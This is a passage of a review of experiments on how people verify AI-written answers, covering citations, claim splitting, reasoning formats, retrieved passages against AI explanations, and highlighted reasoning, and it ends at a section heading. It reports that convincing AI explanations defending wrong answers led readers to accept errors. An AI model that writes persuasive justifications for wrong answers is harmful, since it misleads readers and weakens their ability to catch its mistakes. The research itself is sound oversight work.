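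The results were noisier when the researchers compared times for whole answers. Entailed and abstractive answers took as long to check as quoted ones, or longer, even though they were at least a third shorter. Paraphrased answers took longer than their place on the scale would suggest. They had nearly as many sentences as quoted answers, and each sentence took longer to check.

These totals include only answers in which every sentence had a citation. Otherwise, an answer with few citations would have seemed quick to check, because nobody spent time on its uncited sentences. But the fully cited synthesised answers may be the ones that were easiest to support, and so the easiest to check, which means the true totals for synthesised answers could be higher.

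### Whether the checks catch errors

The annotators judged whether citations supported the answers, not whether the answers were true, and there was no full answer key for checking how often their quick verdicts were right. The researchers reviewed some of the citations that annotators had marked as giving no support. They disagreed with 13 of the 16 rejections for quoted answers and 17 of the 40 for entailed answers. They did not report how many bad citations the annotators had accepted.

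Every timed sentence had at least one citation, so the experiment can't show whether citations save time compared with having none. Worledge and colleagues also say they did not test whether citations help people notice an AI's false statements. They suggest that readers may not look closely enough to find them when checking is slow.

The timings also depend on the links leading to original sources, as they did in the Stanford experiment even after GPT-4 had rewritten the answer. Some systems answer from an AI-written summary of the sources, and their citations may lead only to that summary. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with a summariser that cut the retrieved text to about 8% of its length. An automatic checker rated 86% of citations as good when it compared the answers with the summaries, but 12% when it traced the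 citations back to the original passages. When the system selected whole sentences from the sources instead of summarising them, the figure was 49% for both comparisons.

The true gap may be smaller, because the checker compared each part of a summary with only ten original passages and required one of them to support it on its own. Still, readers who check an answer against an AI's summary can judge it quickly without seeing any of the original evidence.

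Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured how many errors people caught. They asked 66 law students to review debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor. The students checked whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as being filed within the time limit. The files averaged about 55 pages. In half of the experiment, students had only the files. In the other half, an AI assistant also gave a recommendation on each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations linked to the files.

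Students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less on each requirement. They also caught 75 of the 89 defects in the cases, compared with 67 without it. Six of the eight additional defects concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more in the final request than in the original complaint. The time limit may have contributed to the difference. After ten minutes, the website marked every unfinished requirement as met, so slower students could miss defects they never reached.

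The students rejected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they accepted some in cases where students without it had decided correctly. The recommendations and the citations always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. That would take a third group who saw the same recommendations without the citations.

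## Splitting a text into single claims or steps

The annotators in the Stanford experiment judged whole sentences, many of which contained several facts. Claim splitting gives people one fact at a time. People who judge single facts give more similar scores and can say exactly where an error is. But they have more items to judge, someone has to prepare the list, and the splitting can introduce errors.

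### One passage, split and judged

Suppose an AI writes this passage, which contains one error:

"Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel. Nine years later she won another, in Chemistry, and became the first person to receive two."

The table lists the claims in the passage. The middle column states each claim with the names and dates needed to understand it on its own.

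| Claim as split | Claim with context added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She shared the 1903 prize with Pierre | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie | Right |
| She shared it with Henri Becquerel | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel | Right |
| Pierre was her husband | Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband | Right |
| Nine years later she won another | Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1912 | Wrong, it was 1911 |
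| It was in Chemistry | Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Chemistry | Right |
| She became the first person to receive two | Marie Curie was the first person to receive two Nobel Prizes | Right |

The checker then combines the verdicts. Under a strict rule, a sentence fails if any of its claims is wrong, so the first sentence passes and the second fails. Alternatively, the checker can score the whole passage, which gets five out of six claims correct, or 83%. Either way, the reader knows that only the date needs correcting.

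Two sentences have become six items. A less careful tool might add "Marie Curie received a Nobel Prize", which is trivial, and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", which other claims already imply. It might also misread the end of the passage and write "Marie Curie was the first person to receive two Nobel Prizes in Chemistry". That claim is false, because Frederick Sanger was the first, but it isn't in the passage.

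If a reader needs 30 seconds to check each sentence, the original two-sentence passage takes a minute. Checking six claims instead is faster only if they take less than 10 seconds each on average, and eight claims would have to take less than 7.5 seconds each. Some claims will be that quick to check, since a page about the 1903 prize lists both of Curie's co-winners. Others will need a separate search.

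Splitting a text also adds work to automatic checking. *MiniCheck* (2024) found two to four atomic facts in a typical statement from its test sets. Splitting the statements multiplied the computation needed by the same factor but did not consistently improve the verdicts.

### Clause by clause or all at once

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people judge long summaries in small units to find out how best to measure whether a summary is faithful to its source. Of the 44 papers they found in which people judged long summaries, 37 used one overall rating.

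The team used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries, and older language models wrote the rest. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, and the sources averaged several thousand. One group of annotators gave each summary an overall rating. Another group marked each clause as supported by the source or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each summary or clause.

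The researchers split sentences into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation marks. They used clauses, which are coarser than atomic claims, because judging every name and number separately would have cost too much on summaries of this length. The annotators saw each clause highlighted within the summary, so nobody had to add context to it.

The next table shows how far the annotators' scores for the same summary typically lay apart, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

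| Summaries | Overall rating | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

In all three sets, annotators' scores were closer together when they judged clauses, but part of the improvement is arithmetic. Two annotators who each reject two of 20 clauses both give a score of 90, even if they reject different clauses. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses for the stories and 74% for the biomedical articles. Random answers would have matched 25% of the time. The two groups also had different annotators, who used different scales, so the smaller units may not explain the whole difference. On average, both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

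People can also agree with one another and still miss errors. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three freelancers judged 96 AI summaries of short stories sentence by sentence. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but identified only 35 of the 60 summaries that turned out to contain errors. Three of the researchers, who read each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements, identified 43.

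This comparison shows that checkers can agree because they overlook the same things. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then calls her "Karen", but the summary says one man did both. Neither the freelancers nor the researchers noticed. The comparison doesn't show that whole summaries are the better unit, because the researchers had more experience than the freelancers and could talk to each other, and an error that only one freelancer noticed did not count.

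### Time per clause

Krishna and colleagues did not compare how long overall ratings and clause-by-clause judgments took. Their instructions for overall ratings suggested 35 minutes for three summaries of the same biomedical article, including 15 minutes to read the article. That is about 12 minutes per summary. In a separate experiment with stories, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause. A story summary has roughly 20 to 25 clauses, so judging all of them at that pace would take 14 to 17 minutes. These figures don't indicate that judging by clause saves time, but they can't settle which method is faster, because the texts differ and the 12 minutes is based on a suggested time.

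The team also examined whether people could judge fewer clauses. They rescored the summaries using a random half of each annotator's clauses and compared the new ranking with the original. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.78 and 0.89, so, ignoring ties, about 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical articles, judging 30% of the clauses or less produced more spread than giving one overall rating.

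These results make the shortcut look slightly better than it is. The half scores reused verdicts from the full scores, which raises the correlation. Each annotator also got a different half, so about seven eighths of the clauses still had at least one verdict. More importantly, a person who works alone and checks half of the clauses can estimate how good a summary is, but will miss any errors in the other half.

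The separate experiment with stories tested whether highlighting the relevant source sentences helps. The researchers changed a name or inserted a negation in 50 clauses and left 50 others unchanged. Annotators judged the clauses with no highlights, with highlights from an automatic tool, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

| Highlights in the source | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
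|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Automatic | 92% | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Hand-picked highlights cut checking time by almost half for the first five clauses of a summary, but saved almost no time over all the clauses. The researchers attribute this to annotators getting to know the source as they work and remembering where things are after a few clauses. Almost all the annotators they questioned said they had to read the whole source anyway, and most also searched it for keywords.

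This helps to reconcile the result with the experiments on links to phrases and passages, where people saved a great deal of time. Those participants checked only one or a few items per source, so a link spared them most of the search. Someone who checks 25 claims against one document searches mainly at the beginning, so links for the later claims save little time. Links would save more time if the claims came from 25 different documents, because the reader would not become familiar with any of them.

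The quality of the highlights mattered too. The automatic tool included the best source sentence among its top three for 61% of a sample of clauses. Annotators found its highlights least useful for false clauses. The source contained nothing to support those clauses, so annotators had to search the whole document before they could confidently reject them.

### Steps of a calculation

A model's reasoning can be split as well. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave students worked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine with a planted error and one without, and had to say whether each was right and where any error was. The analysis covered 125 undergraduates from two American universities, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to one of four formats:

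- Plain text, with the steps as consecutive paragraphs.
- Interactive text, which showed one step at a time.
- Pseudo-code, with one line per step and a list of current values.
- A diagram, with values as boxes and calculations as arrows between them.

The three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the solution.

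| Format | Right verdicts | Errors located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The share of correct verdicts is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Locating the error is a better test, since its location is much harder to guess. Students using any of the three interactive formats did significantly better on this test than those reading plain text, and the diagram raised the share of errors correctly located by 19 percentage points.

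The time savings are less certain. Students with the diagram were about 10% faster than those with plain text, but individual times varied so much that no difference between any two formats was statistically significant. The abstract still describes the interactive formats as faster. The paper also reports the same test result for verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

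The students with plain text also saw separate steps, so the experiment compares ways of presenting steps, not a split solution with an unsplit one. Showing one step at a time may not be what helped, because students located errors about as often with the pseudo-code format, which did not hide the other steps, as with the interactive text. The colours or the problem summary could explain the improvement in both formats.

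The experiment also concerns reasoning steps rather than sourced facts. One problem asked for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. If a step gives the width as 5 feet, a student can confirm it from the information on the screen by multiplying 10 by 6 and dividing by 12. To check a claim about a court case or a drug trial, a reader still has to find and interpret a source, even after the text has been split into single claims.

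### Split claims with sources

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing sourced prose. The tool splits both an AI answer and the research papers behind it into claims, then matches the two lists. Readers see which of the answer's claims have a counterpart in the papers, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

In the study, 26 NASA scientists and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts on Mars missions, each about 300 words long. They could ask the AI questions while they worked. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler tool that linked sentences in the AI's answers to passages in the papers.

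With PaperTrail, participants trusted the AI less (3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2), but they did not edit its text more, leaving roughly three quarters of the draft unchanged with either tool. They rated PaperTrail as less usable than the other tool and about as mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that learning the new interface may have distracted participants from editing, which had a guideline of 20 minutes.

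The amount of editing doesn't show how many errors people caught, because someone can correct a serious error by changing one word. The main comparison doesn't include time either, although the software logged it. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, mostly because one model call couldn't start until another finished. The researchers excluded 12 people who had finished the study, some because delays had kept them from using the information.

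PaperTrail also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because participants got matched evidence and a list of omissions along with the split claims. An experiment that did would time people checking the same sourced text with the same evidence, once whole and once split. None of the studies described here did this, and a brief search of the literature found no experiment that had.

### What it costs to prepare the claims

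A fair measurement would also count the time someone spends making the list. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded this time while building a dataset of AI answers about videos for *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. Gemini 3 Pro drafted a list of atomic facts for each answer, and two annotators corrected the drafts, for example by replacing pronouns with names and matching each fact to moments in the video.

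Correcting the drafts took an average of 35.7 seconds per sentence, and settling disagreements took another 48.2. The dataset has 80 answers containing 600 sentences, with an average of 25.6 facts per answer, or about 3.4 per sentence. At 84 seconds per sentence, preparing an average answer took about ten and a half minutes, not including the time needed to compare its facts with the video.

The annotators in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment took between 22 and 59 seconds to check a whole sentence against its cited text, so preparing the claims can take longer than the check it is meant to speed up. The tasks differ, since one involved video and the other text, and an ordinary reader would not need a second person's agreement. But even the 35.7 seconds for correcting the drafts would use up any time a single reader was likely to save. Careful preparation makes more sense when many people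 will use the same list, or when researchers need a reliable dataset.

Someone also has to decide which claims are worth checking. Wan and colleagues' annotators set aside general knowledge, such as "Cars are vehicles", and steps of reasoning that the video could not confirm. They agreed on whether a fact needed checking in 73.7% of cases, compared with 86.1% agreement on whether the cited moments supported the facts they checked. To be safe, the researchers kept every fact that at least one annotator had marked as checkable, which added 216 facts to check.

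Several citations in one sentence can multiply the work further. Of the 600 sentences, 89 had more than one citation, and in 71 of these the citations were grouped at the end. The annotators assigned every citation in such a group to every fact in the sentence. A sentence with three facts and two citations can then require six comparisons, while a reader of the original sentence might have looked at each citation once.

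### Errors that splitting introduces

Most readers will not correct a machine's list of claims by hand, so the list's quality matters. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 machine-made claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without context, and three claims were missing from the lists. These 17 faults are few relative to 410 claims, but they average about one per answer.

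These faults affect the reader differently. If a claim makes no sense on its own, the reader has to go back to the original text, which takes time but does little harm. A misstated claim, such as the one that Curie won two prizes in Chemistry, can lead the reader to judge a correct sentence wrong. A missing claim takes no time to check, but any error in it stays in the text.

A tool can also split too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checking model repeatedly accepted a claim on partial evidence when it still contained several facts. A hurried person could make the same mistake. Given the claim "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1912", a reader might see a page about her chemistry prize and approve the claim without checking the year, which was 1911.

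Better instructions for splitting text don't easily solve the problem, because people disagree about what counts as one fact. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, split 13 German administrative documents by hand, with two people working independently on three of them. They revised their guidelines several times, but agreement between annotators still varied widely. Annotators differed over how finely to divide sentences with "and" or "if", and over how much context to repeat in each fact. One of their examples, "The dog was brown and very tall", could count as one fact or two.

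Schmidt and colleagues describe a trade-off behind these disagreements. A claim that can stand alone is long because it has to include names, dates and conditions. A short claim is easier to read but may depend on missing context. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, the claim that John Smith supports government regulations no longer mentions electric vehicles. The language models that Schmidt and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, sometimes left out conditions.

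Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, dealt with this by showing annotators each claim twice, once as split and once with context added. Three of the researchers judged 160 claims from Wikipedia biographies this way, with two people per claim. Even with the added context, they agreed only moderately on how strongly the sources supported the claims, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

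One reason is that a short claim may need evidence from several places. Walden and colleagues then built a larger dataset with GPT-4o mini, in which some claims needed two or three source sentences. Those source sentences were on average almost nine sentences apart.

Highlighting clauses inside the original text, as Krishna and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems. The reader keeps the surrounding sentences in view, no tool rewrites the claims, and nothing drops out because every word belongs to some clause. But a clause such as "she won another, in Chemistry" still contains two facts, and the reader has to notice both.

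## Retrieved passages compared with an AI's explanation

With evidence links and lists of claims, readers still have to judge each claim themselves. An AI model can also read the evidence and write a short explanation of why a claim is right or wrong. Experiments since 2023 have compared such explanations with passages from the source. People decide faster with explanations and give about as many correct verdicts overall, but they miss far more errors when an explanation supports a wrong answer.

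### ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims as true or false in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people with statements based on Wikipedia. Half the claims were true, and each required at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check.

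The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, that a search tool had retrieved. Instead of the paragraphs, the third group saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) had written from them, including its verdict on the claim. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

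People judged 59% of claims correctly with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, or 60% less time. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so a person who copied every verdict would probably have done slightly better than the people who read the explanations.

Results differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly and claims it had got wrong, but the averages combine the two. The table shows how often each group was right about each set, including the groups that never saw ChatGPT's verdict.

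| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation followed it about two thirds of the time and did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have grown suspicious. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic, so they trusted ChatGPT. *Beyond Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a system in which AI agents debate a claim before explaining their verdict. The explanations raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it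 when the system was wrong.

These claims were also harder to check from the passages, and people who had only the passages judged them with just 54% accuracy. One reason is that the search tool missed some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of all claims. ChatGPT was right about 68% of the claims with missing evidence, compared with 80% of the rest, and people with only the passages also did worse on the claims with missing evidence.

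Whether explanations or passages give better average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of right verdicts, the table gives an expected accuracy of

0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) with explanations, and

0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*) with passages.

The two are equal when *p* is about 70%. ChatGPT's 78% was close to this point, which is why the two groups had similar averages. If a better model were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. Explanations would look better on average, but people reading them would still accept about two thirds of the model's wrong verdicts.

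These figures are rough because each group gave only about 70 verdicts on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong. The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary AI text, in which most claims aren't written to deceive.

### When people notice a bad explanation

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, accounting for 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim, in deliberately odd wording, was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

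*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a larger experiment with 308 people. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

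A consistent explanation built on an invented fact gives the reader no such warning. Si and colleagues also showed people arguments for both sides, hoping this would help because at least one side should be right. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it had been right, because people now had to choose between two arguments. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, overall accuracy was roughly 69%, no better than with the retrieved passages.

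Two of the claims show when this method works. One, which is true, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by counting proposed missions as visits and by claiming that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". A reader can reject that argument without a source. The other claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that rank when arguing for the claim, then correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Readers can't tell from the two arguments which rank is right, and some participants chose the wrong one.

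A debate between two AIs may work better than two separate paragraphs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading either a debate or advice from a single AI. Among people with mainstream beliefs about the disease, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after the one-sided advice.

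### Checking extracted answers at CSIRO

Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested retrieved passages and AI explanations as aids for checking AI-written answers. They had 162 members of the general public check entries in a table that an AI had filled in from three popular science articles about threatened animals. The table had five entries for each article: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

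The researchers found no errors in the table that GPT-OSS 20B filled in, so they had the model also write a plausible wrong answer for each entry. They edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and detail. For a study in Scotland, for example, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada. About 30% of the 15 answers each person saw were wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three groups. The first group got the whole article as a PDF. The second got the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer and the name of the entry. The third got an AI-written explanation. The second and third groups could not open the full article.

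| Evidence | Time per answer | Accuracy | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

People took 28% less time with the paragraphs than with the PDF, and 45% less with the explanation. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and the groups were about equally confident in their verdicts. But their acceptance rates clearly differed. People with explanations accepted far more than 70% of the answers, although only 70% were right.

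### How many errors each group caught

The acceptance rate makes it possible to work out what the similar accuracy scores hide. As before, let *w* be the share of wrong answers, *d* the error detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate. A verdict is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, while the acceptance rate counts every accepted answer, right or wrong:

accuracy = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wd*

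acceptance rate = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w*(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *f*, and adding them removes *d*. This gives

*d* = 1/2 + (accuracy − acceptance rate) / 2*w*

*f* = 1 − (accuracy + acceptance rate − *w*) / 2(1 − *w*).

For the PDF group, *d* is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or about 74%. The next table gives approximate results for all three groups, calculated from the published averages with *w* at 30%.

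| Evidence | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Per 100 answers: errors missed | Per 100 answers: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | about 74% | about 9% | 8 | 6 |
| Three paragraphs | about 81% | about 16% | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | about 40% | about 2% | 18 | 1 |

People with explanations missed about 60% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was still close to that of the other groups because they rejected almost no right answers, and most of the answers in the table were right.

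The calculation is approximate because the number of wrong answers must have varied from person to person (30% of 15 is 4.5). If the true share of wrong answers were 27% or 33%, the detection rates would change by up to four percentage points and the false rejection rates by about two.

Irons and colleagues also directly compared the groups' accuracy on wrong answers, which is the error detection rate. The explanation group was significantly less accurate than the PDF group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and less accurate than the paragraph group by 1.78 (the paper misprints the group's name in this comparison). The derived gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points fit these results if individual detection rates had a standard deviation of about 23 to 28 points. That is plausible, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 21 points when each person sees only four or five wrong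 answers. The gap between the PDF and paragraph groups is much smaller and could be due to chance.

The best kind of evidence depends on how serious each type of mistake is. For every 100 answers like these, explanations would save about 13 minutes compared with paragraphs and prevent about ten needless rejections, each of which might require a second look. But people would also accept about 12 more wrong answers. In a dataset for medical research, those errors could matter much more than the 13 minutes saved.

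Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. Suppose only 5% of the answers were wrong and each group kept its detection and false rejection rates. The explanation group would then have the highest accuracy, about 95%, compared with 90% for the PDF group and 84% for the paragraphs group. Yet it would miss three out of five errors.

### Short answers and answers that combine several facts

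The location and the technology are short answers that a reader can usually confirm in one place. The threats, the main finding and the recommended actions are lists or summaries, which Irons and colleagues call synthesised answers. The researchers compared these two types after the main analysis, so this comparison is exploratory.

For the simple answers, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For the synthesised answers, people were more accurate with the PDF than with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate with the PDF than with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

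One synthesised answer concerned the capercaillie, a large grouse whose eggs and chicks fall prey to pine martens. In the study, conservationists left carrion for the predators so they would eat fewer eggs. Nest predation fell from 53% to 22%, and the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. In the wrong version, feeding also worked, but breeding success rose by 35% and sightings of predators fell by 70%. A reader who confirms that the feeding worked still has to check both numbers.

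People with explanations accepted the harder, synthesised answers much more often than either of the other groups. The researchers suggest this was because accepting an answer took less effort than checking it. People with paragraphs accepted fewer synthesised answers than people with the PDF, perhaps because they rejected answers that the three paragraphs didn't fully cover. This would explain why the paragraph group had the highest false rejection rate. A button that opens the full article might prevent many of these rejections, though it would add some time.

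### Automating the search and automating the decision

Irons and colleagues use older research on automation to explain their results. When a machine only gathers information, the person still has to interpret it and decide. If the machine recommends a decision, the person can just agree, and tends to become complacent and know less about the situation.

Retrieving the three paragraphs automated only the search, while generating an explanation also automated part of the decision. A person who received three paragraphs about Scotland still had to notice that they didn't match the answer "Alberta, Canada". When the AI wrote an explanation defending that answer, it made this comparison poorly on the person's behalf.

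The participants' trust ratings fit this account. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the explanations no more than others trusted the paragraphs or the PDF. But people who saw explanations gave the AI that had filled in the table an average trust rating of 5.4, compared with 4.3 from those who saw paragraphs and 4.1 from those who saw the PDF. People who trusted this AI more also accepted more of its answers. It isn't clear which caused the other, because people who had accepted most of the answers may then have concluded that the AI was reliable.

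Unlike the PDF group, however, people with explanations saw a recommendation and didn't have the original text, so even a careful reader could not check whether the AI had described the article correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from the recommendation and how much from the missing source.

### Limits of the CSIRO results

The response times cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how quickly people accepted the errors they missed. By the rates derived above, about 85% of the explanation group's correct verdicts were acceptances of right answers, compared with 74% for the PDF group and 71% for the paragraph group. If rejecting an answer takes longer than accepting it, this mix lowers the explanation group's average time relative to the others. The effect is probably modest, because even if every rejection took twice as long as an acceptance,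 the mix alone would make the explanation group about 11% faster than the paragraph group, less than half of the measured 23%.

The researchers also excluded data from people who hadn't looked at the evidence. They dropped an article if a participant in the PDF group never opened the PDF, or if a participant in the other groups opened the evidence for fewer than four of the five answers. They also dropped articles finished in less than 30 seconds, and replaced anyone who lost two or more of the three articles. The results therefore describe people who mostly opened the evidence. If many people don't open it when they aren't required to, everyday error detection could be worse than these figures with any of the three aids.

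The prompt used to generate the explanations is a more serious problem. The researchers asked the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but participants were reading a defence of the answer by the same model that had produced it. A model told to look for errors might have helped people much more.

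For some of the wrong answers, the model didn't do as asked and instead explained why the answer was incorrect. The researchers kept these explanations but don't report how many there were. They probably helped people reject the wrong answers, so people may have caught fewer than 40% of the errors when the explanation defended the answer.

The short articles probably made the PDF look relatively fast. Each person checked five answers against the same article and could remember where information was, as the annotators did in Krishna and colleagues' highlighting experiment. With a long report and only one answer to check, retrieved paragraphs would probably save more time, if the search tool found the right ones.

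### Explanations with the evidence alongside

In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing people ChatGPT's explanation along with the retrieved passages did not save time or help them catch its errors. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, those with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those with only the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so this difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the explanation helped people use the passages.

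Kim and colleagues found that sources partly offset the effect of explanations. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI's answer, which was sometimes wrong. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table shows the results when the AI's answer was wrong.

| Shown with the wrong answer | People who agreed with it | Average time |
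|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Sources | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

Agreement was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone reduced agreement the most. They also added half a minute compared with having no evidence.

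In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach by letting people open two evidence documents on the same page as the claim. The 208 participants also saw an AI's verdict on the claim, with a percentage for its certainty. When the AI was wrong, participants who were also given an explanation of the verdict used that verdict 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for those given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 35.5% for those given neither. These differences were not statistically significant.

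The explanations in this experiment quoted specific parts of the documents, so readers could compare them with the originals. Some participants wrote that this helped them spot errors in the AI's reasoning. But people with explanations were less likely to open all the evidence (55% to 57%, compared with 83% of people without them). The task also made caution easy, because participants who didn't use the AI's verdict could choose to "do more research" and didn't have to decide whether the claim was true or false. Every group saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more errors with the documents alone.

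AI help can also match or beat a web search on average. In *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people ranging from primary school pupils to master's students checked Chinese news claims with the search engine Baidu, with GPT-4o, or with GPT-4o and web search together. For claims from before GPT-4o's training data ended, the pupils were right 79.3% of the time with GPT-4o and 68.7% with Baidu. The master's students did about equally well with either, at 85.0% with GPT-4o and 85.7% with Baidu. Every group did best with GPT-4o and web search together. But only 48 people took part, about three for each combination of education level and tool. The published accuracy figures also don't separate out the claims that GPT-4o got wrong, so they can't show whether people noticed its errors.

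## Highlighted facts: faster decisions and more missed errors

Highlighting can sway people, as AI explanations can, even though it adds no text in favour of an answer. In one experiment, students checked an AI's answers about a quarter faster when highlights showed which facts came from the question, but they also accepted many more wrong answers.

### How the highlights work

In *HoT* ("Highlighted Chain of Thought"), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2026) had language models link their reasoning to the question. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes a step-by-step answer with the same tags around the phrases that reuse those facts. A simple program turns the tags into coloured highlights.

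One question asks how long a fog bank takes to cover a city 85 miles across if it covers every 5 miles in 241 minutes. The model would tag these three numbers in the question and again in its answer, where it divides 85 by 5 and multiplies the result by 241. A reader can then quickly see where each number came from.

The model learns this format from eight worked examples in its instructions, where a key fact is any phrase needed to answer the question. The model writes both the tags and the text, and no program checks whether it tagged every important fact or used the facts properly. In SymGen, by contrast, a program copies each linked value from the table.

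Tagging also made five models from 2024 about two to three percentage points more accurate on most groups of tasks. This gain does not depend on anyone seeing the colours.

### The experiment with 63 students

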